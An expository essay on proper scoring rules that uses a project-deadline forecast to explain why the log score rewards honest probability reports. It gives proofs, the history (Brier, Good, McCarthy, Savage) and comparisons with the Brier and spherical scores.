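# Rewarding honest forecasts with the log score once outcomes are known

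## Paying for a forecast that can only be checked later

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The first scoring rules came from weather forecasting, where meteorologists wanted to tell good forecasters from bad ones even though a forecast of a 30% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong when it rains. Economists and psychologists have since used scoring rules to get probabilities from people who know more than the person asking, and machine learning researchers use them to train and test models. One of the oldest is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If a forecaster's pay rises linearly with the log score, and the forecaster cares only about average pay, the forecaster does best by stating the probability they actually believe.

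Suppose an organisation has a project due on 30 June. In January it asks a forecaster for the probability that the project will finish by that date, so that it can decide how much to spend on cover in case the work runs late. The forecaster might be an engineer on the project, an outside consultant or an AI system. The forecaster's belief, p, is the probability they really assign to an on-time finish. Their report, q, is the probability they state, which may differ from p.

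The organisation sees the forecaster's report q in January and learns in the summer whether the project finished on time, but it never sees the forecaster's belief p. The outcome does not reveal p either, since a project that finishes on time is consistent with a belief of 0.7 or 0.3. Any payment can therefore depend only on the report and the outcome, and the problem is to find one that makes q = p the forecaster's best choice.

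### What the number means

Probability here means degree of belief. A belief of 0.7 that the project will finish on time means that the forecaster would be equally happy to win a prize if it does or to win the same prize for drawing a red ball from an urn with 70 red balls in 100. Leonard Savage, an American statistician who helped found this view, called it personal probability. It suits one-off events, which have no long-run frequency. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary that reproduces much of Savage's last paper in English, gives the example of rain tomorrow morning. Tomorrow morning happens only once, and although one can speak of how often it rains in "similar" situations, someone still has to judge which situations are similar.

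Forecasters may not always have an exact probability p in mind. Savage thought this vagueness was a major obstacle, and he remarked that people often change their first answers a good deal once they think through what those answers imply. He also reported a general feeling among those who had experimented on themselves and others that regular practice with scoring rules helps people arrive at probabilities faster and more accurately. He conceded that this claim would be hard to test and even hard to state precisely.

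Asking forecasters for a number was once controversial. In his lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, Border traces the practice of attaching rough probabilities to weather forecasts to W. E. Cooke in Western Australia in 1905. E. B. Garriott, an American critic, objected that "our public insist upon having our forecasts expressed concisely and in unequivocal terms." The organisation in the example has good reason to ask for a probability, because a forecaster who answers "yes, it should finish" might believe 0.55 or 0.95, and the sensible amount of cover differs greatly between the two.

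Expected value is the average of the possible payments, each weighted by its probability. If the forecaster believes the probability of an on-time finish is 0.7, and will receive $1,000 for an on-time finish and nothing otherwise, the expected payment is 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $0 = $700. Any single payment would be either $1,000 or nothing, but if the belief were accurate, payments over many such arrangements would average out to $700 per forecast.

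### Payments that fail

The simplest contract is a flat fee, say $500 for an answer. The forecaster gets $500 whether they report 0.7, 0.2 or whatever the project manager would like to hear. They lose no money by reporting honestly, but they also earn nothing extra for honesty or for spending an afternoon reading the project's accounts. Many people will still do a decent job. McCarthy (1981), in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik about payment for advice and contract work, guessed that society often works better than the theory predicts because people want to do what others expect of them, regardless of the reward. That is a fair defence of flat fees for a conscientious consultant, but a weaker one when the forecaster has some other interest in the answer, because a flat fee provides no incentive to counter that interest.

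Under a second scheme, the forecaster says "yes" or "no", wins a point if correct and loses a point if not. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter Zhang and Ding wrote for a forecasting course, shows that this scheme cannot separate a forecaster who understands the odds from an overconfident one. Suppose each event in a set has a 60% chance of happening. One forecaster knows this, while another, Jean, is certain that every event will happen. Both say "yes" to every event, so they finish with the same total.

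So perhaps the organisation should ask for a probability and pay in proportion to it. Say it pays $1,000 times the probability that the forecaster placed on what actually happened: $1,000 × q if the project finishes on time, and $1,000 × (1 − q) if it does not. This looks reasonable. More confidence in the truth earns more money, and more confidence in a falsehood earns less. But work out the expected payment, in thousands of dollars, for a forecaster whose belief is 0.7:

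0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expression rises with q up to q = 1. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected payment of $580, while a report of 1 has an expected payment of $700, so honesty costs the forecaster $120. For a general belief p, the slope is 2p − 1, so the best report is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below it. At exactly one half, every report has the same expected payment. Forecasters who believe 0.55 and forecasters who believe 0.95 would all report 1, so the organisation would collect yes-or-no answers instead of the probabilities it wanted.

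Bessler (1989) tested in a laboratory whether people exploit a scoring rule under which honesty is not the best strategy. The experiment admitted only subjects whose choices showed that they valued money linearly over the range of the rewards. This matters because someone who dislikes risk might avoid an extreme report even when it pays more on average. Subjects who forecast over many periods behaved as the theory predicts, but inexperienced subjects sometimes failed to find the best strategy in the early periods. A bad payment rule may therefore look harmless in a short trial but encourage dishonest forecasts later, once forecasters have learned how it works.

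### Proper scoring rules and the log score

What the organisation needs is a rule with the right maximum. Write S(q, outcome) for the score that a report q earns when a given outcome occurs, with higher scores better. The expected score of a forecaster who believes p and reports q is

p × S(q, on time) + (1 − p) × S(q, late).

A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report has a higher expected score than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Border points out that a constant payment is proper, since every report earns the same amount. Only a strictly proper rule gives the forecaster a positive reason to report p.

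The log score, which is strictly proper, is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats. A forecaster who reported a 0.7 probability that the project would finish on time scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it does and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it is late. The best possible score is 0, which goes to a forecaster who gave probability 1 to what happened, and every other score is negative. Only comparisons between scores matter, so the negative sign is not a problem. In an example from Zhang and Ding, a forecaster who gave snow a 30% chance scores about −1.2 when it snows, and one who gave it 10% scores about −2.3.

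For the forecaster who believes 0.7, the expected rewards come out as follows, with the flat fee set at 1 unit.

| Report q | Flat fee | Probability placed on the outcome | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.66 | −0.765 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.70 | minus infinity |

Only the last column has its highest value at the honest report. A few lines of calculus show that the same holds for every belief, which four rows alone can't prove. The bottom right entry is minus infinity because a forecaster who reports certainty and turns out to be wrong scores the logarithm of zero, and even a 30% chance of that score makes the whole average minus infinity.

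Machine learning researchers usually reverse the sign of the log score and call the result log loss, so lower is better. The forecaster who reported 0.7 on a project that finished has a log loss of 0.36. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in their mathematical review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent work treats scores as penalties to minimise, although one of the field's most influential papers treats them as rewards to maximise. Readers therefore have to check which convention each paper uses.

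The other widely used rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A report of 0.7 has a Brier score of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the project finishes on time and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The Brier score is also strictly proper, and it differs from the log score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open evaluates its forecasters with the Brier score, while Metaculus, a similar site, uses the log score.

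A score on one question reflects both skill and luck. Over many questions, one can also check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and the frequency with which the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred projects a 0.7 probability of finishing on time and about seventy do, the forecaster is well calibrated at 0.7. Brier (1950) gives an early example of poor calibration in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, which tabulates 85 forecasts of rain. When the stated chance was between 80% and 100%, rain fell in only half the cases. Rain was more frequent when the stated chance was higher, so the forecasts carried information, but the stated probabilities were much too high. Good calibration is not enough by itself, because a forecaster who gives every project the overall on-time rate can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone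 tell one project from another.

### Where the rules came from

Glenn Brier, who worked at the United States Weather Bureau, wrote that a forecaster facing an arbitrary scoring system may resort to "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. His remedy was the squared-error score, which in its original form adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes and so runs from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. In his worked example, rain fell on three of ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. The Bureau's short-range forecasting staff tried the method on six-hour rain forecasts, and some of them disliked it at first. Brier attributed part of their reaction to disillusionment at how seldom they could forecast rain with much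 confidence.

Savage called Brier's paper the earliest known reference to proper scoring rules, and Waghmare and Ziegel likewise credit Brier with showing that his scoring rule rewards a forecaster's most accurate estimate. Border is less sure and finds the argument hard to follow, with some justification. Brier derives only that a forecaster who must give the same forecast on every occasion does best to state the observed frequency. The score also encourages forecasters to report their honest belief about each single occasion, but Brier asserts this more than he proves it.

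The statistician I. J. Good introduced the log score at a conference in Cambridge in 1951 and published it in 1952 in *Rational Decisions*. John McCarthy followed with the general theory in 1956. Waghmare and Ziegel regard him as the first to state clearly what it means for a rule to be proper. He also characterised all proper rules, but did not publish a proof. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) generalised his result in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* using convex analysis, the mathematics of bowl-shaped functions, and Border credits them with the full proof.

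In the 1981 letter, McCarthy recalled that he had imagined paying a weatherman. He wanted a payment that would lead the weatherman to forecast honestly and also to run, at his own expense, the experiments the client would have chosen. The solution was, in effect, to sell the weatherman the client's business and add a fair side bet on the weather. In the project example, the forecaster would take over the gains and losses that depend on the finishing date, and would then investigate exactly as much as those stakes justified. McCarthy knew that few forecasters could afford this. He also mentioned that the mathematician Andrew Gleason had found an error in the 1956 paper affecting the case of two possible outcomes, and that he, McCarthy, had never understood exactly what was at issue. The project has two possible outcomes, but there is a direct proof that the log score rewards honesty in that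 case, and it does not depend on McCarthy's theorem.

Savage's paper appeared in December 1971, a month after his death. Most of it is mathematics that ties scoring rules to the foundations of personal probability. The final section turns to practice, because Savage thought the mathematics alone would mislead readers. In that section he worried about large payments, very small probabilities, experts who disagree, and events that nobody observes because the expert's advice prevented them.

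### The procedure

For the organisation and its project, the whole arrangement runs in seven steps.

1. Write the question. "Will the project finish by 30 June?" needs a definition of "finish", a time zone and a named person or source to settle doubtful cases.
2. Take the report. The forecaster states q, and the organisation records it with the date, before anyone knows the outcome. The forecaster should also know the scoring rule in advance, since a rule that the forecaster learns about afterwards cannot have influenced the report.
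3. Wait. Here that takes about five months, during which the forecaster may learn more, leave the organisation or gain some influence over the project.
4. Resolve the question. The named person or source decides officially whether the project finished on time.
5. Calculate the score: ln q if it did, ln(1 − q) if it did not.
6. Reward the forecaster by a formula, fixed in advance, that turns the score into money, reputation or, for a language model, a training signal.
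7. Judge the record. After many questions the organisation compares average scores and checks calibration, and decides whose reports to rely on next time.

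## Why an honest report earns the best expected log score

Border credits I. J. Good with the first proof that the log score is strictly proper. With two possible outcomes, the proof takes one derivative.

### Two outcomes

A forecaster who believes the project will finish on time with probability p, and who reports q, has an expected log score of

E(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Start with a belief strictly between 0 and 1. Such a forecaster can ignore reports of exactly 0 or 1, because each risks a score of minus infinity on an outcome that the forecaster thinks possible. For reports in between, the derivative of ln q is 1/q, so the slope of the expected score is

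E′(q) = p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive, so the slope has the same sign as p − q. The expected score therefore rises while q is below p and falls once q is above p, so its only maximum is at q = p. If the forecaster is certain of an on-time finish, the expected score is ln q, which is highest at q = 1. If the forecaster is certain of a late finish, it is ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.

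The slope also explains why the log score works where a payment proportional to the probability fails. Suppose a forecaster who believes the probability of an on-time finish is 0.7 has reported 0.8 and is considering adding another 0.01. This would raise the score for an on-time finish by about 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125 and lower the score for a late finish by about 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. The expected change is 0.7 × 0.0125 − 0.3 × 0.05, or about −0.006, so the forecaster should lower the report instead. Each further step towards certainty brings a smaller possible gain and a larger possible loss under the log score, whereas the two stay equal all the way up to 1 under the proportional payment.

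### Many outcomes

Now suppose the organisation asks for the probabilities of three outcomes: the project finishes by 30 June, in July, or later. Derivatives are clumsy here because the probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. A neater proof uses the fact that ln x is at most x − 1 for any positive x, with equality only at x = 1. The line x − 1 touches the curve ln x at x = 1, where both have height 0 and slope 1, and the curve bends downwards everywhere, so it stays below the line on both sides. For example, ln 2 is 0.69, which is less than 1, and ln 0.5 is −0.69, which is less than −0.5.

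Number the outcomes, and write pᵢ for the forecaster's belief in outcome i and qᵢ for the reported probability. Outcomes that the forecaster thinks impossible add nothing to the expected score, so the sums below leave them out. The expected score of the report minus the expected score of honesty is

Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

Put x = qᵢ/pᵢ into the fact about logarithms:

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

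Therefore, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. A report ties with it only if every ratio qᵢ/pᵢ equals 1, which means the report matches the belief exactly. This result is called Gibbs' inequality.

If the forecaster believes the three finishing periods have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, an honest report has an expected score of −0.802 nats. Reporting 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 lowers it to −0.972. The last step of the proof requires the reported probabilities to add up to no more than 1. Without this limit, forecasters would enter 100% for every period and get a perfect score whatever happened.

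### The cost of a misreport

The gap between the two expected scores is the amount that a forecaster expects to lose by misreporting:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

Misreporting a belief lowers the forecaster's expected log score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the belief to the report. This divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. For a belief of 0.7 and a report of 0.9, it is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154 nats. The expected score is −0.611 for reporting 0.7 and −0.765 for reporting 0.9, a difference of the same 0.154 nats.

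The table shows how much expected score the same forecaster loses by giving other reports. The dollar figures assume the organisation pays $1,000 per nat.

| Report (belief 0.7) | Expected loss in nats | Expected loss at $1,000 per nat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.082 | $82 |
| 0.65 | 0.006 | $6 |
| 0.75 | 0.006 | $6 |
| 0.80 | 0.028 | $28 |
| 0.90 | 0.154 | $154 |
| 0.99 | 0.778 | $778 |

A small misreport lowers the expected score only slightly, by roughly (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that the loss under a proper score behaves locally like a squared distance. The log score therefore gives a forecaster a strong reason not to report 0.99 instead of 0.7, but hardly any reason not to round 0.72 to 0.7.

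A misreport of a given size lowers the expected score more when the belief is close to 0 or 1. Reporting four percentage points above a belief of 0.5 lowers it by 0.003 nats, while reporting four points above a belief of 0.95 lowers it by 0.041. The loss also changes if the belief and the report are swapped. Someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 expects to lose 0.154 nats, while someone who believes 0.9 and reports 0.7 expects to lose 0.116.

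### Proper scores and convex curves

The log score is one of infinitely many proper scores, and they all come from the same construction. Write G(p) for the expected score of an honest forecaster whose belief is p. For the log score,

G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

An honest forecaster's expected score is the negative of entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. Plotted against the forecaster's belief p, it makes a U shape, with a value of 0 at both ends and a minimum of −0.693 at one half. An honest forecaster whose belief is near 0 or 1 therefore expects a better score than one whose belief is near one half. Neyman (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that this is desirable, since better-informed forecasters should expect higher scores.

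If the report q is held fixed and the belief p varies, the expected score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is a straight line in p. Its height at p = 1 is the score for an on-time finish, and its height at p = 0 is the score for a late one. The line meets the curve G at p = q, where the report is honest, and lies below G at every other belief, because a forecaster with that belief would do better to report it than to report q. Since G is smooth, the line is tangent to it at p = q. G is the upper edge of all these lines, and the upper edge of a family of straight lines is convex, meaning that a straight line drawn between two points on the curve never dips below it.

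*Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts* (2025), a set of online notes, derives the result in this direction, from the score to the curve. The more useful half of the McCarthy–Savage characterisation goes the other way. Take any strictly convex smooth curve G over the beliefs from 0 to 1. When the forecaster reports q, draw the tangent at q, and read off its height at the right-hand edge for an on-time finish and at the left-hand edge for a late one:

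S(q, on time) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

S(q, late) = G(q) − qG′(q)

If a forecaster believes p and reports q, their expected score is the height of this tangent at p, which is below G(p) unless q = p. So only the honest report maximizes the expected score, and the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent at p is the expected score lost by misreporting. When G is negative entropy, this gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Neyman extends the argument to any number of outcomes by replacing the tangent line with a tangent plane.

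Negative entropy has slope G′(q) = ln q − ln(1 − q), and substituting this into the formulas gives back ln q and ln(1 − q). The curve q² − q instead gives −(1 − q)² and −q², which is the Brier score with its sign reversed. For the proportional payment, the honest expected payment, p² + (1 − p)², is also a convex curve, but the line for a report of 0.7 has slope 0.4, while the curve has slope 0.8 at that point. The line therefore crosses the curve instead of being tangent to it, so some forecasters gain by lying.

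The graph of negative entropy becomes vertical as p approaches 0 or 1, so the tangent there has no finite height at the opposite edge, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong scores minus infinity. *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions* (Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2010) allows scores with no lower limit in a separate part of its theorem, which covers beliefs that give every outcome some positive probability. Waghmare and Ziegel credit a 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery with the general version, which also covers forecasts of continuous quantities such as an exact finishing time.

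### Constants and multipliers

Organisations rarely want to hand out negative numbers, but they can rescale and shift the log score without changing which report is best. If an organisation pays a × (log score) + b, where a > 0, the expected payment for reporting q is a × E(q) + b, which is highest at the same q as E(q). If a were negative, the best report would become the worst. Switching from natural logarithms to base 2 also leaves the best report unchanged, because it only divides every score by ln 2, or about 0.693.

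Waghmare and Ziegel note that the added amount can be any function of the outcome without changing which report has the highest expected payment. For example, a $200 bonus for an on-time finish adds $200 × p to the expected payment whatever the forecaster reports.

Adding an amount that depends on the report can weaken the incentive to be honest. Border ran into a version of this problem when proving McCarthy's theorem. The line for each report has to touch the curve as well as have the right slope. If it is only parallel to the tangent, and its height can vary with the report, the resulting rule may reward some reports simply for being made.

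### Paying for evidence

The log score also rewards a forecaster for finding things out. Suppose the forecaster starts with a belief of 0.7 and could spend an afternoon reading the project's accounts, which will look either clean or overspent. The forecaster thinks the accounts will look clean with probability 0.9 if the project will finish on time and 0.3 if it will be late.

The chance of clean accounts is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If they are clean, the belief in an on-time finish rises to 0.63/0.72 = 0.875. If they show overspending, which has probability 0.28, it falls to 0.07/0.28 = 0.25. An honest report after clean accounts has an expected score of −0.377 nats, and one after overspent accounts has −0.562. The average before opening the accounts is

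0.72 × (−0.377) + 0.28 × (−0.562) = −0.429.

Without reading the accounts, the forecaster expects a score of −0.611, so reading them raises the expected score by 0.182 nats. At $1,000 per nat, a forecaster who cares only about money should read them if the afternoon costs them less than $182.

The figure of 0.182 is the mutual information between the accounts and the finishing date. To see why, write x for the outcome and y for the evidence. Seeing the evidence changes the score from ln P(x) to ln P(x | y), where P(x | y) is the probability of x given y. Averaged over every combination of outcome and evidence, the gain is

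Σ P(x, y) ln [P(x | y)/P(x)],

which is the definition of mutual information. It equals the average fall in entropy that the evidence brings about. If the evidence has no bearing on the outcome, P(x | y) equals P(x) for every combination, and the gain is zero.

Evidence can sometimes make the forecaster expect a worse score than before. If something in the accounts moved the belief from 0.7 to 0.5, the expected score would fall from −0.611 to −0.693. The forecaster is still better off for having looked, because at a belief of 0.5 the old report of 0.7 has an expected score of −0.780. Such evidence shows that the original forecast was less reliable than it seemed, and other possible findings make up for the fall on average. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, state that more information never lowers the expected score under any strictly proper scoring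 rule, and raises it unless every forecast stays the same. This assumes that the forecaster interprets the evidence correctly, since someone who misreads the accounts can end up with a worse forecast than they began with.

The multiplier a doesn't affect which report is best, but it does affect how much research is worth doing. A LessWrong post, *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, treats the multiplier as a price per unit of information and argues that it should reflect how important the question is. If the organisation paid $100 per nat instead of $1,000, the accounts would be worth only $18 to the forecaster, who probably wouldn't read them. The post also suggests lowering the price once key information becomes public, since the organisation then gets that information for free.

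However, the log score may reward information that the organisation doesn't need. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley used a measure derived from Shannon's work to design experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. The organisation in the example must decide how much cover to buy, and moving a forecast from 0.97 to 0.99 might earn the forecaster something without changing that decision. Fang and colleagues address this mismatch by starting from the value that the person asking places on each possible report. If this value forms a convex curve, the tangent construction turns it into a proper score, and the expert will produce a report only when it is worth more than it costs to produce.

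### The assumptions behind the proofs

Both proofs are short because they leave a good deal out. They hold under these conditions:

- The forecaster wants the highest expected score. Border and Fang and colleagues both say so at the outset, but a forecaster who dislikes risk may want something else.
- The forecaster has no other stake. A project manager who privately rewards optimism adds a term to the forecaster's expected payoff that depends on q, and the maximum moves.
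- The forecaster cannot affect the outcome. Both proofs hold p fixed while q varies, which fails if the report, or the forecaster's own work on the project, changes the chance of finishing on time.
- The organisation scores the report against what really happened. If the official decision can be wrong, the best report is the probability of that decision, which may differ from the probability of the event.
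- The score carries the same weight whichever outcome occurs. If a late finish counts double, or is more likely to be scored at all, the two terms in E(q) have different multipliers and the best report is no longer p.

The list omits accuracy because neither proof needs it. The p in E(q) is whatever the forecaster believes, whether or not it is accurate, and the proofs show only that reporting this belief maximises the score the forecaster expects. Suppose a forecaster sincerely gives every project a 0.9 chance of finishing on time, when only 70% of them do. The forecaster expects an average score of −0.325 nats but will receive about −0.765 over many projects. A forecaster who reported 0.7 each time would average −0.611. The difference of 0.154 nats is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as before, which Neyman interprets both as the score lost by lying about a correct belief and as the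 score lost by honestly reporting a mistaken one. An organisation looking only at the scores could not tell whether the forecaster had exaggerated a belief of 0.7 or had really believed 0.9.

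## Choosing the log score over other proper scores

Infinitely many scores reward honesty, and they differ in how much they penalize each kind of mistake. Besides the log and Brier scores, the usual candidate is the spherical score, which divides the probability given to what happened by the square root of the sum of all the squared reported probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

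The table gives all three scores for a yes-or-no question. "Right" means the event happened, and "wrong" means it did not. Lower is better for the Brier score, and higher is better for the other two.

| Report | Log, right | Log, wrong | Brier, right | Brier, wrong | Spherical, right | Spherical, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.994 | 0.110 |
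| 0.99 | −0.010 | −4.605 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | −6.908 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

Raising a forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 gains a forecaster little under either the log score or the Brier score if the forecast is right. If it is wrong, the change adds 2.3 nats to the log score penalty, and going on to 0.9999 adds another 2.3. The change from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.018 to the Brier penalty, which can never exceed 1.

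Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, describe the choice of score as a value judgement about whether 0.01 and 0.001 are quite different probabilities, which favours the log score, or very similar ones, which favours the Brier score. If a forecaster believes 1% but reports 0.1%, their expected Brier loss rises by as much as if they believed 50% and reported 50.9%. Their expected log loss rises by as much as if they believed 50% and reported 58%.

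### Scoring only what happened

With three or more outcomes, the scores can disagree about which forecaster did better. For example, the project could finish by 30 June, in July, or after July. One forecaster gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another gives 0.63, 0.35 and 0.02. The project finishes by 30 June. The log score favours the second forecaster, with −0.462 against −0.511. The Brier score, summed over the three outcomes, is 0.240 for the first and 0.260 for the second, so it favours the first, who gave the actual outcome a lower probability. The spherical score also favours the first.

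A score is local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. For a yes-or-no question, every score is local, because one probability fixes the other. *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) studied tests in which students give a probability to each answer. It proved that, for three or more outcomes, the log score is the only score that is both proper and local, apart from multiplying it by a constant or adding one.

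The proof is short. Write f(x) for the score of a forecaster who gave probability x to what happened. If honesty is best, then starting from an honest report, no small shift of probability from one outcome to another can raise the expected score. Moving a small amount ε from outcome 2 to outcome 1 changes the expected score by about

ε × [p₁f′(p₁) − p₂f′(p₂)].

The bracket must be zero, because otherwise the forecaster could raise the expected score by shifting probability in one direction or the other. So p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂). Because a third outcome can take up the remaining probability, this holds for any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1, so xf′(x) has the same value c everywhere between 0 and 1. Then f′(x) = c/x, and f(x) is c ln x plus a constant. With only two outcomes, p₂ must equal 1 − p₁, and the condition requires only that xf′(x) = (1 − x)f′(1 − x). The Brier score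 satisfies this because both sides equal 2x(1 − x).

This argument assumes that f has a slope. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that the assumption is unnecessary. A local score that always improves as the probability given to the truth rises, and is strictly proper for three outcomes, must have a slope everywhere between 0 and 1. This fails for two outcomes. McCutcheon's counterexample is the Brier score with an added penalty of 1 whenever the truth received a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, and a penalty of 3 whenever it received less than 1/3. This score jumps at two points but is still strictly proper.

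McCutcheon illustrates the case for a local score with a coin of uncertain bias and a die, also of uncertain bias, that is rolled only if the coin lands tails. Amy gives 0.7 to heads, 0.1 to tails and a six, and 0.2 to tails and no six. Beatrice gives 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Amy's Brier score is 0.140, which is worse than Beatrice's 0.135, although they agreed about the coin. They disagreed only about the die, to which Amy gave a one-third chance of a six and Beatrice one half. Amy could complain that she scored worse because of a die that was never rolled. I find no good answer to that complaint in the literature, and it would be an awkward one to receive about a pay scheme.

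Locality is a disadvantage when the outcomes come in an order. If the question has twelve monthly answers and the project finishes in July, the log score gives no credit for a high probability on August. The ranked probability score does, because it applies squared errors to cumulative probabilities. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) cites a comparison of British inflation forecasts in which the ranked probability score separated individual forecasters better than the ordinary quadratic score did.

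### Adding up the scores

The probability of two events together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so a forecaster's log score for both events together equals the score for the first plus the score for the second given the first.

With the log score, the organisation can split a question into stages or ask it whole without changing a consistent forecaster's total. Suppose the project depends on a delivery due in March. In January the forecaster gives the delivery a 0.8 probability of arriving on time. It arrives on time, and the forecaster then gives the project a 0.9 probability of finishing by 30 June, which it does. The two scores are ln 0.8 = −0.223 and ln 0.9 = −0.105, a total of −0.329 after rounding. If the organisation had asked in January for the probability of both, a consistent forecaster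 would have said 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and ln 0.72 is also −0.329.

The Brier score lacks this property, and scoring events together rather than separately can even reverse the ranking of two forecasters. In an example from McCutcheon, one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, while another gives 1/3 and 4/5, and both treat the two cities as independent. It rains in both. If the Brier scores for each city are added up, the second forecaster is ahead, with 0.484 against 0.500 (lower is better). If the forecasts are scored once on the four possible combinations of weather, the first is ahead, with 0.750 against 0.844. The second forecaster is ahead either way under the log score. The difference also matters in practice when a question has many parts. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors can unfold in 2⁶³ ways, and computing the Brier score for the whole tournament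 requires a probability for every one of them, while computing the log score requires only the 63 probabilities for the matches that took place.

The sum of the log scores over a whole record is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to everything that happened, which statisticians call the log likelihood. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, points out that this interpretation assumes independent events. It also holds when each forecast takes account of the outcomes before it, as in the delivery example. It fails when one strike delays ten projects that were all forecast in January, because the sum then counts the strike ten times.

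The difference between two forecasters' totals is the log of a Bayes factor, the ratio by which the evidence should shift the odds between two hypotheses. A rival who had given 0.6 to the delivery and 0.7 to the finish would have a total of −0.868, 0.539 nats behind. The Bayes factor is the exponential of 0.539, which is 0.72/0.42, or 1.71. Someone who began with even odds on which forecaster had the right probabilities should now favor the higher scorer by 1.71 to 1, a probability of 63%. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) reports that no other scoring rule is consistent with using Bayes factors to reweight experts in this way.

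### Zero and very small probabilities

Shuford and colleagues proved the log score unique, but thought its infinite penalty for a mistaken zero made it impossible to use, and asked "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?" McCutcheon replies that the penalty is infinite only when the forecast is exactly zero. A forecaster who gave the outcome one chance in a trillion loses about 28 nats, which is large but finite. McCutcheon thinks the infinite penalty is fair because someone who really held a zero probability would accept bets against the event at any odds and keep losing them.

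That argument is stronger in principle than in practice. Greenberg, who designed an app for practising calibration, wanted no single prediction to dominate a player's total. Under the log score, one wrong report of 0.999 cancels the lead over a constant 0.5 that a forecaster gains from about eleven correct reports of 0.9, compared with about three under the Brier score. Beginners often make such mistakes, and Greenberg speculates that a few large losses could scare them off confident forecasts altogether. Clipping reports to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999 limits the damage, but one wrong report can still lose several nats.

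The economist Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, considered a different use of scores, comparing theories that predict experimental results. He objected to the log score because a theory seldom gives a good reason to set a very small probability at 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁰, but this arbitrary choice can decide the comparison. McCutcheon answers with a coin toss that has a third outcome, such as landing on its edge. If the true probability of that outcome is 10⁻⁵, a forecaster who says 10⁻¹⁰ loses only about 0.0001 nats on average, because the outcome is so rare. Even a forecaster who says 10⁻⁵⁰ loses only about 0.001 nats. Where small probabilities are common, as with the possible courses of a tournament, forecasters can calculate them from ordinary probabilities, so they have reasons for the values they give.

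The reply is sound on average, but an organisation with a short record can't rely on the average. If the coin lands on its edge, the forecaster who said 10⁻¹⁰ finishes 11.5 nats behind one who said 10⁻⁵, and the ordinary tosses in a short record will make up almost none of that. The gap is real evidence if the forecasters meant those numbers, but it is a fault in the score if they typed a string of zeros to mean "negligible".

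### Distance and direction of error

Selten also wanted a score to be neutral between theories, meaning that if one of two theories is true, the false one should lose the same amount whichever of the two it is. Only the quadratic score, which is the Brier score up to rescaling, meets this condition and three milder ones. The log score meets the three milder conditions but is not neutral, as the unequal losses for swapping 0.7 and 0.9 showed.

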